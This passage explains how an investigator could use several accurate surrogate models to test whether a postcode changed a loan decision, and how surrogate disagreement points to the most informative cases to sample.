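An investigator could do the same in the loan case if applicants' letters included their scores. The woman was 29 points short of approval. If every accurate surrogate gives a north-bank postcode at least 29 points more than hers, they all imply that she would have got the loan if she lived on the north bank. If some accurate surrogates give it 50 points more and others none, the investigator can't tell from the letters whether she would have. The range of these differences also depends on which inputs the investigator collected and which types of surrogate they tried, so a narrow range could still be wrong.

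A wide range is also useful because the investigator can look for the cases on which the surrogates disagree most. In the rent example, those are the south-bank tenants with high rents. A few more letters from them might help identify the rule more than another thousand from people who fit the usual pattern.
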